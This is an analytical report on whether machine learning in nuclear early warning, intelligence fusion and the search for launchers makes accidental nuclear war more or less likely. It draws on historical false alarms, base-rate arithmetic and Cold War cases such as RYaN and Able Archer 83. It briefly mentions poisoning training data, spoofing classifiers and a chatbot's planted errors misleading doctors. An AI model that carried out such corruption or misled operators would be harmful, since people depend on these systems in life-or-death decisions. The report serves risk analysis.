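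A better program for telling missiles from clouds might have prevented the alarm of 1983, but it would not have prevented these two, in which the sensors worked and the error arose later in the system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, and that "human safeguards" would stop it from going too far. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, pointing out that a false alert might have ended worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

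### Where machine learning could enter early warning

Missile warning systems have used automation for decades. A background paper from SIPRI (2024) describes their software as rule-based. The software detects a launch in the sensor data, calculates the trajectory and passes the result to human operators, who validate it. Machine learning could supplement or replace the rules at several stages between the sensors and the operators.

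The earliest stage is detection. American Defense Support Program satellites swept a line of about 6,000 infrared detectors across their view of the Earth every ten seconds, and removed most of the natural background before sending data to the ground. A trained model could learn how that background changes with clouds, seasons and the angle of the sun, and use this to pick out a faint missile plume sooner or ignore a bright cloud.

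Once the system has detected something, it must classify it. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Agahi adds that AI could look for odd patterns in the readings that point to a broken sensor. This might help with failures like those of 1979 and 1980, provided the tool also monitored the computers and message links.

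Fusion combines the data from several sensors into one picture. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the engine should merge satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports, and show results within five seconds of receiving the data. It should also issue alerts with confidence scores, and these alerts could go to an analyst or directly into automated processes.

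The last stage is presentation, which determines what an operator sees first. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) promotes AI that puts the most important details first and simplifies the display. This could help a tired crew, but an operator who sees only the simplified picture may miss a detail that reveals an error, such as the number of missiles, which first made Petrov doubt the alarm.

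The public record contains plans and prototypes but little about systems in use. The September 2026 request was a call for proposals. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that AI for nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, from the same month, finds signs in contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering systems meant to predict nuclear launches. The two accounts are compatible, since low-priority work can still go ahead. SIPRI reports that India is investigating deep learning for radar, and that Russia is reportedly developing an AI control capability for its S-500 air defence system.

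The United States is also replacing its missile-warning satellites. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon 2026) reports that the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which began launching in 1970, left service in September 2026. Designers are therefore making choices now about software that may stay in use for decades.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

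An alarm from an accurate system can still be almost certainly false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that a warning system examines a stream of events, such as flashes of infrared light. Let p be the probability that an event belongs to a real attack, before anyone knows what the system makes of it. Let d be the probability that the system raises an alarm if the attack is real, and f the probability that it raises one if there is no attack. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an alarm is real:

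P(attack | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose, for illustration, that one event in 10 million is a real attack, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm for one harmless event in 10,000. In 10 million events, there would be one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 0.1% of alarms would signal a real attack.

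| Situation | Prior probability of attack, per event | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, original system | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | about 0.1% |
| Peacetime, improved system | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | about 9% |
| Crisis, original system | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 50% |
| Crisis, improved system | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 99% |

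Even if false alarms fell a hundredfold, ten out of eleven peacetime alarms would be false. In a crisis, an alarm from the original system has about an even chance of being real, with the same sensors and software, because the prior probability of an attack is higher. That probability is a human estimate. If a government wrongly believes that its enemy is preparing to strike, it will treat an alarm as having an even chance of being real when the true chance is still one in a thousand. Soviet leaders in September 1983 were at risk of this mistake.

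A model's confidence score can mislead operators because it depends on how common attacks were in the training data. A model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events learns, in effect, that half of all events are attacks. With the error rates of the original system, it would give an alarm a score of 99.99%. That score would be correct for the training data, but in peacetime it would be too high by a factor of about a thousand. Engineers could correct for this if they knew the true prior probability of nuclear war, but nobody does. It would be safer if the score measured only how well the signal matched a missile, and operators judged the probability of war themselves.

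Petrov reasoned in roughly this way, without the mathematics. He thought the United States was very unlikely to attack with only five missiles even if it had decided on war, so the small number reported suggested to him that the alarm was false.

### Why a second sensor helps

The traditional remedy for false alarms is a second sensor. Suppose two sensors each have the original system's error rates and their errors are independent, so that a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on the other no more likely. Both would raise a false alarm in only one in 100 million harmless events. In peacetime, an alarm on both would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 0.1% for an alarm on one. Requiring both to raise an alarm would slightly reduce the share of attacks detected, from 99% to about 98%.

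It is just as useful to know that a second sensor has detected nothing. In the crisis example, an alarm on one sensor means a 50% chance of attack. If the other sensor should also have detected the attack but shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. Brzezinski learned in his third phone call in 1979 that other warning systems showed no attack.

Sensors are easiest to make independent when they work on different physical principles. Podvig (1994) explains that the Soviet Union meant its satellites, which detected heat, and its radars, which detected reflected radio waves, to complement each other in this way. It never completed the radar network, so it had to rely more on the satellites. Two sensors of the same kind offer less protection. In December 1982, for example, radio noise from the sun produced warning information at two Soviet radar sites, Sevastopol and Balkhash, according to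 *C3I False Alarms*, a list of Soviet and Russian incidents.

A second sensor probably helped Russia recognize a false alarm on 25 January 1995, when its radars detected a rocket rising from an island off Norway. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights, but scientists did not usually launch that type there. Forden and colleagues show that its stages burned out and separated at speeds and heights that made it look like an American submarine-launched Trident missile. Its path was also consistent with a plan to blind Russian radars with high-altitude nuclear explosions before a larger attack. President Yeltsin helped assess the alarm. Russia's satellites were monitoring the missile fields in the United States and detected no launches, which probably persuaded Russian leaders that no large attack was coming.

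Machine learning could remove this protection without anyone changing the sensors. If one contractor builds the models that interpret both the infrared and the radar data, and trains them on the same simulated attacks, a wrong assumption in the simulations may lead both models to make the same mistake at the same time. Even if only 1 in 100 false alarms on the first sensor came with a false alarm on the second, an alarm on both in peacetime would be correct about 9% of the time instead of 91%. If half did, the figure would be about 0.2%, hardly better than with one sensor.

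Shanahan warns about errors that pass between systems but gives no measurements of how strongly the errors of such models would overlap. The overlap would probably depend on how much training data, design and pre-processing the models shared. A military buyer could measure it by running both models on the same difficult cases and counting how often they failed together. The buyer could also keep a simple rule-based detector on one of the sensors, or show operators the raw data. People discovered the error in the American alarms by looking at what the sensors had recorded.

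### Training data for an attack that has never happened

SIPRI lists a lack of good data among the obstacles to using AI in nuclear systems. Early warning has this problem because no country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack. Satellites have recorded many missile tests, space launches and shorter-range missiles, including the Scuds that Iraq fired in 1991. A model can learn from these recordings what a rocket looks like, but they contain no examples of a massed nuclear strike, with hundreds of missiles rising together and an enemy trying to jam or blind the sensors.

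Developers therefore have to simulate attacks, and the simulations reflect their beliefs about how an enemy would fight. If an enemy attacked differently, the model might miss or misread the attack. Petrov's belief that no one would start a war with five missiles was also untested, and an enemy who knew of it could have exploited it.

Few of the many harmless events a warning satellite records could be mistaken for a missile launch. The alignment of sun, cloud, base and satellite behind the 1983 alarm had not occurred before in the system's short working life. Forden and colleagues note that Russia later gained more than 15 years of records of natural phenomena and modified the system to filter out such reflections of sunlight from clouds. Those records would be valuable for training a model today, but less useful for a new satellite with different detectors in a different orbit, such as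 the United States is now preparing.

The same shortage limits testing. To be 95% confident that a system raises fewer than one false alarm per million events, a tester would need about three million harmless events without a false alarm. That may be feasible, because sensors record so many harmless events. To be equally confident that the system detects at least 99% of attacks, the tester would need about 300 real attacks without a miss. Test launches can show that the sensors detect a single rocket, but estimates of how reliably the system detects attacks will always depend on simulation.

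### A model of war by false alarm

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate how often false alarms would lead the United States or Russia to launch. They call the result inadvertent war, which in this report's terms is accidental escalation. The figures below come from their June 2013 preprint, which they say differs significantly from the published version.

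Barrett and colleagues' model follows the American procedure for handling warnings. One sensor's alarm prompts a Missile Display Conference, in which operators investigate it. If a second sensor system seems to confirm the attack, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence in the threat, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who decides whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian procedures are similar, and treat the 1983 satellite alarm as roughly equivalent to the second conference and the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm to the third.

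The model is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how separate failures combine into an accident. In the model, false alarms arrive at random, at a constant average rate. For each type of alarm, the model multiplies this rate by the probability of each further failure that a launch would require, such as officials taking the alarm to the president and the president believing it. Adding the results for all types gives the annual rate of mistaken launches, x, and the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−x).

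In calm times the model requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor. In a crisis, one alarm can be enough if operators fail to resolve it in time. The probability that they fail is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available to decide and y is the average time they need to resolve an alarm, most likely about 3.5 minutes. The appendix to Barrett and colleagues gives a best guess of about 20 minutes for an American decision in a crisis if the apparent attack comes from land-based missiles, and 3.25 minutes if it comes from submarines. With these values, operators would fail to resolve 0.3% of alarms about land-based missiles in time and about 40% of alarms about submarine missiles.

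From 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year. At the midpoint of that range, 149, a three-week crisis would bring about nine. The chance that at least one would remain unexplained at the deadline would be about 3% if all of them concerned land-based missiles and about 97% if all concerned submarine missiles. In the submarine case, software that halved the time needed to check an alarm would reduce the chance only to about 75%, while a hundredfold fall in the number of alarms would reduce it to about 3%.

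Combining all the steps, Barrett and colleagues estimate a median probability of mistaken launch of 0.9% a year and a mean of 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never launch on an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%. These ranges are so wide that a mistaken launch could be something a person would probably never see in their lifetime or something likely to happen within a few decades.

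The most important inputs are also among the least certain. Nobody has ever launched in response to a false alarm, and the researchers found only one case, in 1995, in which a leader seemed to face that choice in calm times. From this case they derived a distribution for the probability of launch with an average of one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. These averages result from the statistical method and the lack of data, and are very little evidence of how presidents behave. A leader who knew how often alarms are false might be far less willing to launch.

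The other inputs also have weaknesses. The false-alarm rates were about 30 years old in 2013, because NORAD stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. The researchers think they probably overestimated the likelihood of a US–Russian crisis, and they left out many ways in which warning could fail. They checked the result against history, but this rules out very little, because 37 years without a mistaken launch would be surprising only if the annual probability were above 8%. They recommend paying more attention to ranges and trends than to particular numbers.

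The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, lengthening the missiles' flight time, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both secretly lowered the alert level of their forces half the time, it would fall to 0.5%. Neither measure needs AI. The first would require a way to verify where the submarines were, and the second might tempt a country to attack if it learned to detect when its enemy's forces were off alert.

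Reducing false alarms also lowers the risk in the model, but less than proportionally. This is partly because the method treats each past alarm that officials did not take to the president as evidence that they will not take the next one to the president either. With fewer past alarms, there is more doubt about what officials would do.

### Would better warning make nuclear war less likely?

The risk of a mistaken launch depends on the number of false alarms and on the chance that leaders act on one. If machine learning made false alarms a hundred times rarer, the total risk would rise only if leaders became more than a hundred times as likely to launch on each one. That large margin favours better detection, but the chance that leaders act on a false alarm has so far been very small, so it could rise by a large factor.

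Officers could come to trust an improved system more because its false alarms would be so rare. If the system in the example examined 10,000 events a year, it would raise about one false alarm a year before the improvement and about one a century after it. Most officers would never see one in their careers. When one came, the officers on duty would have no experience of doubting the system, and training alone may not protect them, as it did not protect the doctors who followed a chatbot's planted errors. Exercises with realistic false alarms could give crews some practice, as long as the simulated attacks stayed off the live displays.

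Machine learning could also give leaders more time to think by recognising a missile's plume earlier or ruling out a broken sensor within seconds. Podvig observes in a later study that the time available is so short that assessment and decision have to be almost automatic, with little chance to correct an error. Extra minutes would be most valuable if governments used them to check the warning, but a government could also use them to plan a faster launch. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s once war plans included an option to launch while under attack. China, which Acton thought was considering such a policy, might find it more attractive if it trusted its warning system more.

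New kinds of error from machine learning are harder to weigh, because rule-based systems already fail on events their designers did not expect. The Russian radars of 1995 almost certainly followed fixed rules, and an unfamiliar research rocket met them. Engineers could at least read those rules afterwards to see which had failed. A learned model might have identified the rocket correctly, or it might have failed on some other launch for reasons nobody could reconstruct.

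An adversary could try to cause such failures on purpose. It might shape a missile's flight so that a model classified it as a satellite launch, or set off repeated false alarms until operators stopped believing them. A third party that wanted a war between two others might imitate an attack. Deceiving a warning satellite is much harder than altering a digital photograph because the attacker has to produce real heat in the right place. A second type of sensor makes it harder still. Corrupting the training data or the software that combines the sensors' readings would probably be easier, and one successful intrusion there could affect the readings from every sensor at once.

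Machine learning seems likely to reduce the danger where it helps people check an alarm, and where governments keep their sensors independent and do not adopt faster launch plans because of it. The case for using it is weakest for a single system that merges all the evidence into one score, especially if that evidence includes intelligence about the enemy's intentions. According to Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of them could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, alarming intelligence and one faulty sensor could therefore have been enough. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained sensor failure, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat such a failure as a sign of attack. A strike on a warning radar could therefore be mistaken for the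 start of a nuclear attack.

An analyst who sees the intelligence and the sensor alarm separately can ask whether the intelligence is reliable. If software has combined them into one score, the analyst may count the same fear of an attack twice, once in the score and again when interpreting the score. In 1983 the Soviet Union had both a faulty satellite system and an intelligence service that was looking hard for evidence of an American attack.

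## Soviet and US attempts to read logistics data as warning of attack

The Soviet search for evidence of an American attack was called Operation RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, told his officers that the new US administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. Memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the operation, according to the CIA (1997).

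Radars and satellites could give Moscow only minutes of warning of an attack. But a country preparing for war has to move fuel, spare parts, medicine and people, and an enemy that noticed these movements might get days of warning.

Much of what is public about RYaN comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the White House and the US government released in 2015. Its sources included Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, and many others whose names censors removed. The review uses the name RYaN for both a computer model of the balance of power and a worldwide search for signs of an attack.

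### The KGB's computer model

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. In the 1970s Soviet military and economic specialists built a program to measure how close the United States was to that point. It contained 40,000 weighted items of data, and about 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The Advisory Board reported that the designers chose factors they thought had decided the Second World War, but it did not have the list of items.

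The program set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at a fixed value of 100 and scored Soviet power against it. The experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, a pre-emptive Soviet attack would follow within a few weeks. The Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had based any war plan on the score.

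Because the score was a ratio, it could fall when nobody was preparing an attack. If the score was 45, a 12.5% rise in American power would have lowered it to 40 even if Soviet power had stayed the same. The model measured capability, so the drop would have been the same whether the Americans were arming to deter a war or to start one. Its users had already assumed what the United States would do with that capability.

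The Advisory Board suspected that a numerical model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The Board could not tell how much the monthly reports influenced the Politburo.

### The list of warning signs

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London office a standing order to uncover NATO preparations for a nuclear attack. Headquarters expected seven to ten days to pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. Officers had to report every two weeks, even when they had found nothing new.

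Some of the signs they looked for were military, such as the airfields and logistics of the president's airborne command post. Others were further removed from war, such as movements of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles lists more from East German files, including heavier maintenance of nuclear missiles, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and unusually full car parks at government buildings.

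The Stasi, East Germany's security service, worked on the same problem. Its *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) states that Stasi units covered 226 of the 292 signs in the catalogue. Freight was easier to watch than political and military leaders, where coverage needed the most improvement. The Stasi also had no reliable way to monitor the West's strategic nuclear forces.

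The report proposed more signs from trade and transport, such as the withdrawal of lorries and railway wagons, or vaccine production beyond what epidemics and exports required. Several of the proposed signs covered changes in either direction, such as a halt or a sharp increase in military transit through East Germany. Another sign was Western intelligence services trying to keep to their usual routine when events should have made them busier. Because the report treated both activity and calm as possible signs of war, watching for them could hardly reassure anyone.

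A long list of signs also produces coincidences. Suppose that each of 292 signs independently has a 1% chance of appearing on an ordinary day. On average about three would appear each day, and at least one would appear on 95% of days. Ten or more would appear together only about one day in a thousand, so an analyst might reasonably take ten signs seriously if signs really were independent. But a military exercise, a public holiday or a political crisis can set off many of them at once.

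*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records KGB Major General Shapkin's warning not to be deceived by a large number of signs. He also pointed out that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a surprise attack might need few of the preparations on the list. He wanted to keep only the signs that an attacker could not avoid giving.

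### Reports that fed the fear

The KGB's London officers did not believe an attack was imminent, but they sent headquarters what it asked for. When headquarters asked about blood drives, the officers reported a local campaign for donors, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the head of the office had an officer send a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a US base in England. The information came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked strategically important.

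The Advisory Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. KGB field reports usually did not identify their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from a secret. Headquarters also sent its own alarming assessments to London, telling officers, for example, that a NATO plan for better crisis communications was another sign of a coming attack. If an officer then found something similar, his finding would seem to confirm the assessment, even though the assessment had prompted him to look for it.

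These examples are good evidence of how the reporting worked, but weaker evidence that it frightened Soviet leaders in November 1983, because the best documented ones date from the following March. But two London officers had already complained that Moscow was wrong about American intentions, and they thought their own office's alarmist reports might be partly to blame.

By August 1984 the KGB had a partial remedy. It no longer gave field officers the list of signs, only broader tasks based on it, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid stock phrases in their reports, as Wolf noted. Officers are less likely to report what headquarters wants to hear if they don't know what that is.

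### How close Able Archer 83 came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. NATO held such an exercise every year, but this one used new message procedures and simulated the move from normal readiness to full alert. Some US aircraft left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

The Advisory Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviet Union. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. All flights except intelligence missions stopped from 4 to 10 November, which the Advisory Board thought was meant to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. It also thought that some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. But it found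 it hard to judge how worried the Soviets were, and US intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. The National Security Archive (2015), which spent 12 years trying to obtain the review, concluded from it that the war scare was real.

Miles disagrees. East German and Czechoslovak files show that their armed forces knew the exercise's script and treated it as an exercise. The Stasi's spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic matters. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the simulated use of nuclear weapons, when a real attack would have been easiest to hide. The Advisory Board says only that the alert had apparently ended by 11 November.

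Miles also argues that RYaN could not have raised the alarm because it was still a research project. That autumn Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that nobody had yet made any central decisions about RYaN, according to the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983). In 1986 the Stasi still had to work out how to use computers for early warning.

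Kryuchkov's remark is strong evidence against the idea that an automated system nearly started a war. The search for signs of attack may still have had an effect, because KGB offices had received their orders months earlier and were already sending reports. The Advisory Board's claim that the KGB's model was producing monthly scores is hard to reconcile with Miles's account, unless the model and the warning system had reached different stages.

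Both sides of the debate rely on incomplete evidence. The Advisory Board drew on Western intelligence and defectors, and according to Miles, most of the evidence for a near-war comes from Gordievsky's recollections. Miles relies on the archives of Soviet allies and the memories of former Soviet officials, because the KGB's archives are mostly closed. Those officials may have had reasons to play down a panic, and the East Germans may not have known what Moscow feared.

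The evidence suggests that parts of the Soviet armed forces took unusual precautions, but that the leadership did not come close to ordering an attack. The main danger was that something else, such as another satellite alarm, might have happened that week. The September alarm came six weeks earlier, when no NATO nuclear exercise was under way.

### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The United States later tried a similar idea with machine learning. General Glen VanHerck, then head of NORAD and US Northern Command, held the first Global Information Dominance Experiment in December 2020 and two more in March and July 2021. The third involved all 11 US combatant commands, and its scenario included a threat to supply routes such as the Panama Canal.

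The experiments used data that the United States already collected from satellites, radars and other sensors, but analysts often examined this data late or not at all. Software combined the data, looked for unusual activity and alerted a person, who could then order a closer look by satellite. For example, it might detect a foreign submarine preparing to leave port. VanHerck told reporters in July 2021 that commanders could gain days of warning instead of minutes or hours, which they could use to send messages to an adversary, move forces or give the president more options. He said humans would still make the decisions.

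In 1986 the Stasi set up a situation room on the principle that unusual events are meaningful only when compared with a record of normal ones. Software can keep such a record for thousands of places and apply the same standard to each. It also has no career motive to please a superior by reporting a blood drive as a sign of attack.

Alerts can create a feedback loop. If an alert sends a satellite to photograph a base more often, the extra pictures will reveal more unusual events, even if activity at the base has not changed. Software that counts the events without allowing for the number of pictures will rate the base as increasingly suspicious. Training a model on past analysts' reports could cause a similar problem, because the model would learn what analysts chose to report as well as what happened.

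The experiments showed that the commands could share and examine data faster, but not that the software can predict an attack days ahead. A submarine preparing to sail will probably sail, but it may be going on patrol, to an exercise or to war. VanHerck gave no rate of false alerts or count of events the software missed, so his claim of days of warning is a claim about detecting activity early.

In 2023 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took over the experiments and used them to test a network linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced a first working version of the network in February 2024. Because the experiments had grown beyond their original purpose, the network's progress is little evidence of whether the warnings were accurate. The Pentagon still wants to merge many sources of warning,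 and in September 2026 it issued a request for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine".

### Automated maintenance and supply

Armed forces also use machine learning on their own logistics. Predictive maintenance software compares sensor readings and repair records with past failures and recommends replacing a part before it breaks. Similar software forecasts how much fuel and how many spare parts each base will need. The US Air Force has applied predictive maintenance to the KC-135, a tanker that can refuel nuclear bombers.

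The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2022 that the US armed services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance in the 20 years since the Pentagon adopted it as policy. Some units described successes, but the services did not consistently measure the effects, so they could not say how much predictive maintenance improved readiness.

Better maintenance could make nuclear war less likely by making retaliation more certain. In the early 1980s only about 15–18% of Soviet missile submarines were on patrol or in transit, and the Advisory Board thought bombers might need days to prepare. Soviet leaders had reason to fear that a surprise attack would destroy most of these forces. A state that can keep more submarines at sea has less reason to use its weapons early. Shanahan counts weapon safety and security among the uses of AI that may bring clear value at little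 risk.

An adversary may see the same improvement as a threat. In May 1981 the Soviet navy ordered missile submarines under repair to be ready to launch within 48 hours instead of eight days. The Advisory Board interpreted this as a response to fear of a surprise attack, but shorter preparation times would also help a navy that planned to strike first.

Automation could produce misleading signs of attack in several ways. These are hypothetical, because no public record connects an automated supply or repair decision to a nuclear alarm.

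After an update, software might detect the same worn part in many bombers at once. The air force would ground them, send parts to several bases and then return an unusually large number of aircraft to service. From a satellite, this could resemble the pause in Soviet flights in November 1983. Supply software might also send fuel and parts to forward bases after forecasting that a crisis would increase flying. If the adversary's software detected the shipments and the adversary's commanders raised readiness, the first state's software would forecast still more demand. Each side could then appear to the other to be preparing for war, although neither government had decided to.

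Even when people made all the decisions, logistics data did not show why they had made them. In March 1984 the Politburo decided not to lend military trucks for the harvest, for the first time since 1968, when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. The next month an East German ammunition plant began working around the clock. US intelligence agencies concluded that year that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board treated the same kinds of activity as evidence that Soviet leaders had seen such a danger.

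A state could reduce the danger by announcing large movements in advance, spreading out deliveries to nuclear bases and requiring a person to approve unusual orders during a crisis. Announcements would reveal some military information, and an adversary might suspect a trick, since the Soviet Union used exercises as cover for its invasion of Czechoslovakia. But they would still give the adversary's analysts an innocent explanation to test.

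### When earlier warning helps

Logistics can give real warning. In January 2022 US officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies towards its troops near Ukraine. The KGB had also looked for blood drives, but donor campaigns in London happen in peacetime too. Sending blood to an army massed on a border is rare and expensive, and the blood soon spoils. The United States had months to publish intelligence, warn Moscow and negotiate, but Russia invaded anyway. The warning did not tempt Washington to attack first, because US nuclear forces were not in danger and President Biden had ruled out sending troops to fight.

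A leader who fears a nuclear attack on his own country faces a harder choice. Let p be the probability that the enemy will attack, D the loss if it strikes first, and s the share of that loss that the leader thinks he could avoid by striking first himself. Waiting has an expected loss of p × D, while striking first has a loss of (1 − s) × D. Striking first appears better only if:

p > 1 − s

The leader would need to be more than 90% sure of an attack if he thinks a first strike would avoid 10% of the loss, but only 40% sure if he thinks it would avoid 60%. The calculation leaves out moral objections and his uncertainty about how much of the loss a first strike would avoid, both of which favour waiting, but it shows why the same warning is more dangerous when the state receiving it expects a large advantage from going first. According to the Advisory Board, Soviet military writings consistently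 gave the overwhelming advantage to the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first.

Extra days help when the leader can use them to check the evidence and lower p. They are more dangerous if s shrinks each day, for example because the enemy is dispersing its missiles. The advantage of striking first is then greatest at the first sign of preparation, when the evidence is weakest. Earlier warning is therefore safest for a state whose nuclear forces can survive an attack, because such a state loses little by waiting.

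How a country responds to a warning also matters, because moving its forces may set off the other side's warning signs. During the Able Archer exercise, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, learned that Soviet forces had raised their alert and advised against raising the American one. The Advisory Board thought the officers running the exercise had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet activity might mean.

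It recommended that intelligence estimates list each plausible explanation of the evidence, with its rough probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. Warning software could do the same in its alerts, listing maintenance and exercises as possible explanations alongside preparation for war. An unlikely explanation can still deserve attention if wrongly rejecting it would be dangerous. In 1984, for example, analysts might reasonably have thought that Soviet fear was probably propaganda and still have avoided provocative exercises in case it was real.

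## The search for mobile missile launchers and submarines

A government with hidden submarines and truck-mounted missiles can take time to check a warning of attack. Missile silos are less secure because they don't move, so an enemy can target them in advance. Machine learning could help an enemy find the submarines and mobile missiles by sorting satellite images, radio signals and underwater sound faster than people can.

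Better search for mobile launchers and submarines could make nuclear war more likely even if neither side put AI into a nuclear system. One leader would think he could avoid a larger share of his country's losses by striking first. The other, afraid of losing his weapons, would be more inclined to use them early or launch on warning. If that fear lasted for years, he might also build more.

An attacker trying to disarm an enemy would have to destroy or disable every weapon, because a single surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage. But Loss (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, a paper for a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that a leader who already thought a nuclear attack was imminent might settle for a "good enough" strike that reduced the damage. Imperfect search tools could therefore be dangerous in a crisis, even if no leader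 would attack because of them in calm times.

Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime and send them out when they raise their alert level, according to the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* The launchers are safer once they leave, but the hours before may be dangerous. Satellites that cannot follow a launcher down a road may still detect preparations for its departure. Steve Fetter and Jaganath Sankaran (2024) argue in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that this could give an attacker who thought war was imminent a reason to strike before the launchers dispersed. The same is true of submarines in port and bombers at their bases.

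### From a satellite image to a strike

An attacker first has to collect data on the places where launchers might be. Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and over land they have both about 30% of the time on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked the hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases in 2021 and found that cameras could have observed all four at once in less than 1% of hours.

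Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite receives as it moves to simulate a much larger antenna and produce detailed images. Another kind of radar detects moving vehicles by the Doppler shift, the change in frequency of an echo from a moving object. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger shift than the vehicle's. Aircraft and drones can get closer, but they cannot fly over an enemy's territory in peacetime, and air defences could shoot them down in war. Satellites can also locate a launcher by its radio signals, if it sends any.

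Machine learning probably helps most with the next step, which is to detect objects in the data that could be launchers. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can examine, and that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. The US military has funded research on software that searches satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch a missile.

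The software then has to distinguish launchers from other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force missile-recognition program trained on images taken at a slant. On images taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. An attacker who relied on that figure would greatly overestimate the attack's chance of success.

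As with missile alarms, even a very accurate program can produce many false results, because there are so many more trucks than launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers on its roads among a million ordinary trucks. The program finds 95 of the launchers and mistakes only one truck in 10,000 for a launcher. It will report 195 targets, of which 100 are trucks. If it mistakes one truck in 1,000, it will report about 1,100 targets, and only 9% of them will be launchers. Fetter and Sankaran cite about 100 false targets for every real one at an error rate of one in 10,000, which would fit a country with a million other vehicles for each launcher.

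This imbalance also makes the software harder to train. In the same example, a program that called every vehicle an ordinary truck would be right 99.99% of the time but would find no launchers. Loss warns that a program trained on few pictures of launchers can learn to give this useless answer. Developers can create artificial pictures of launchers, but the program may then mistake trucks that resemble the artificial launchers for real ones. The shortage of pictures may be less serious for some countries' launchers. China, for example, has driven its launchers through Beijing in parades, and photographs of them are public.

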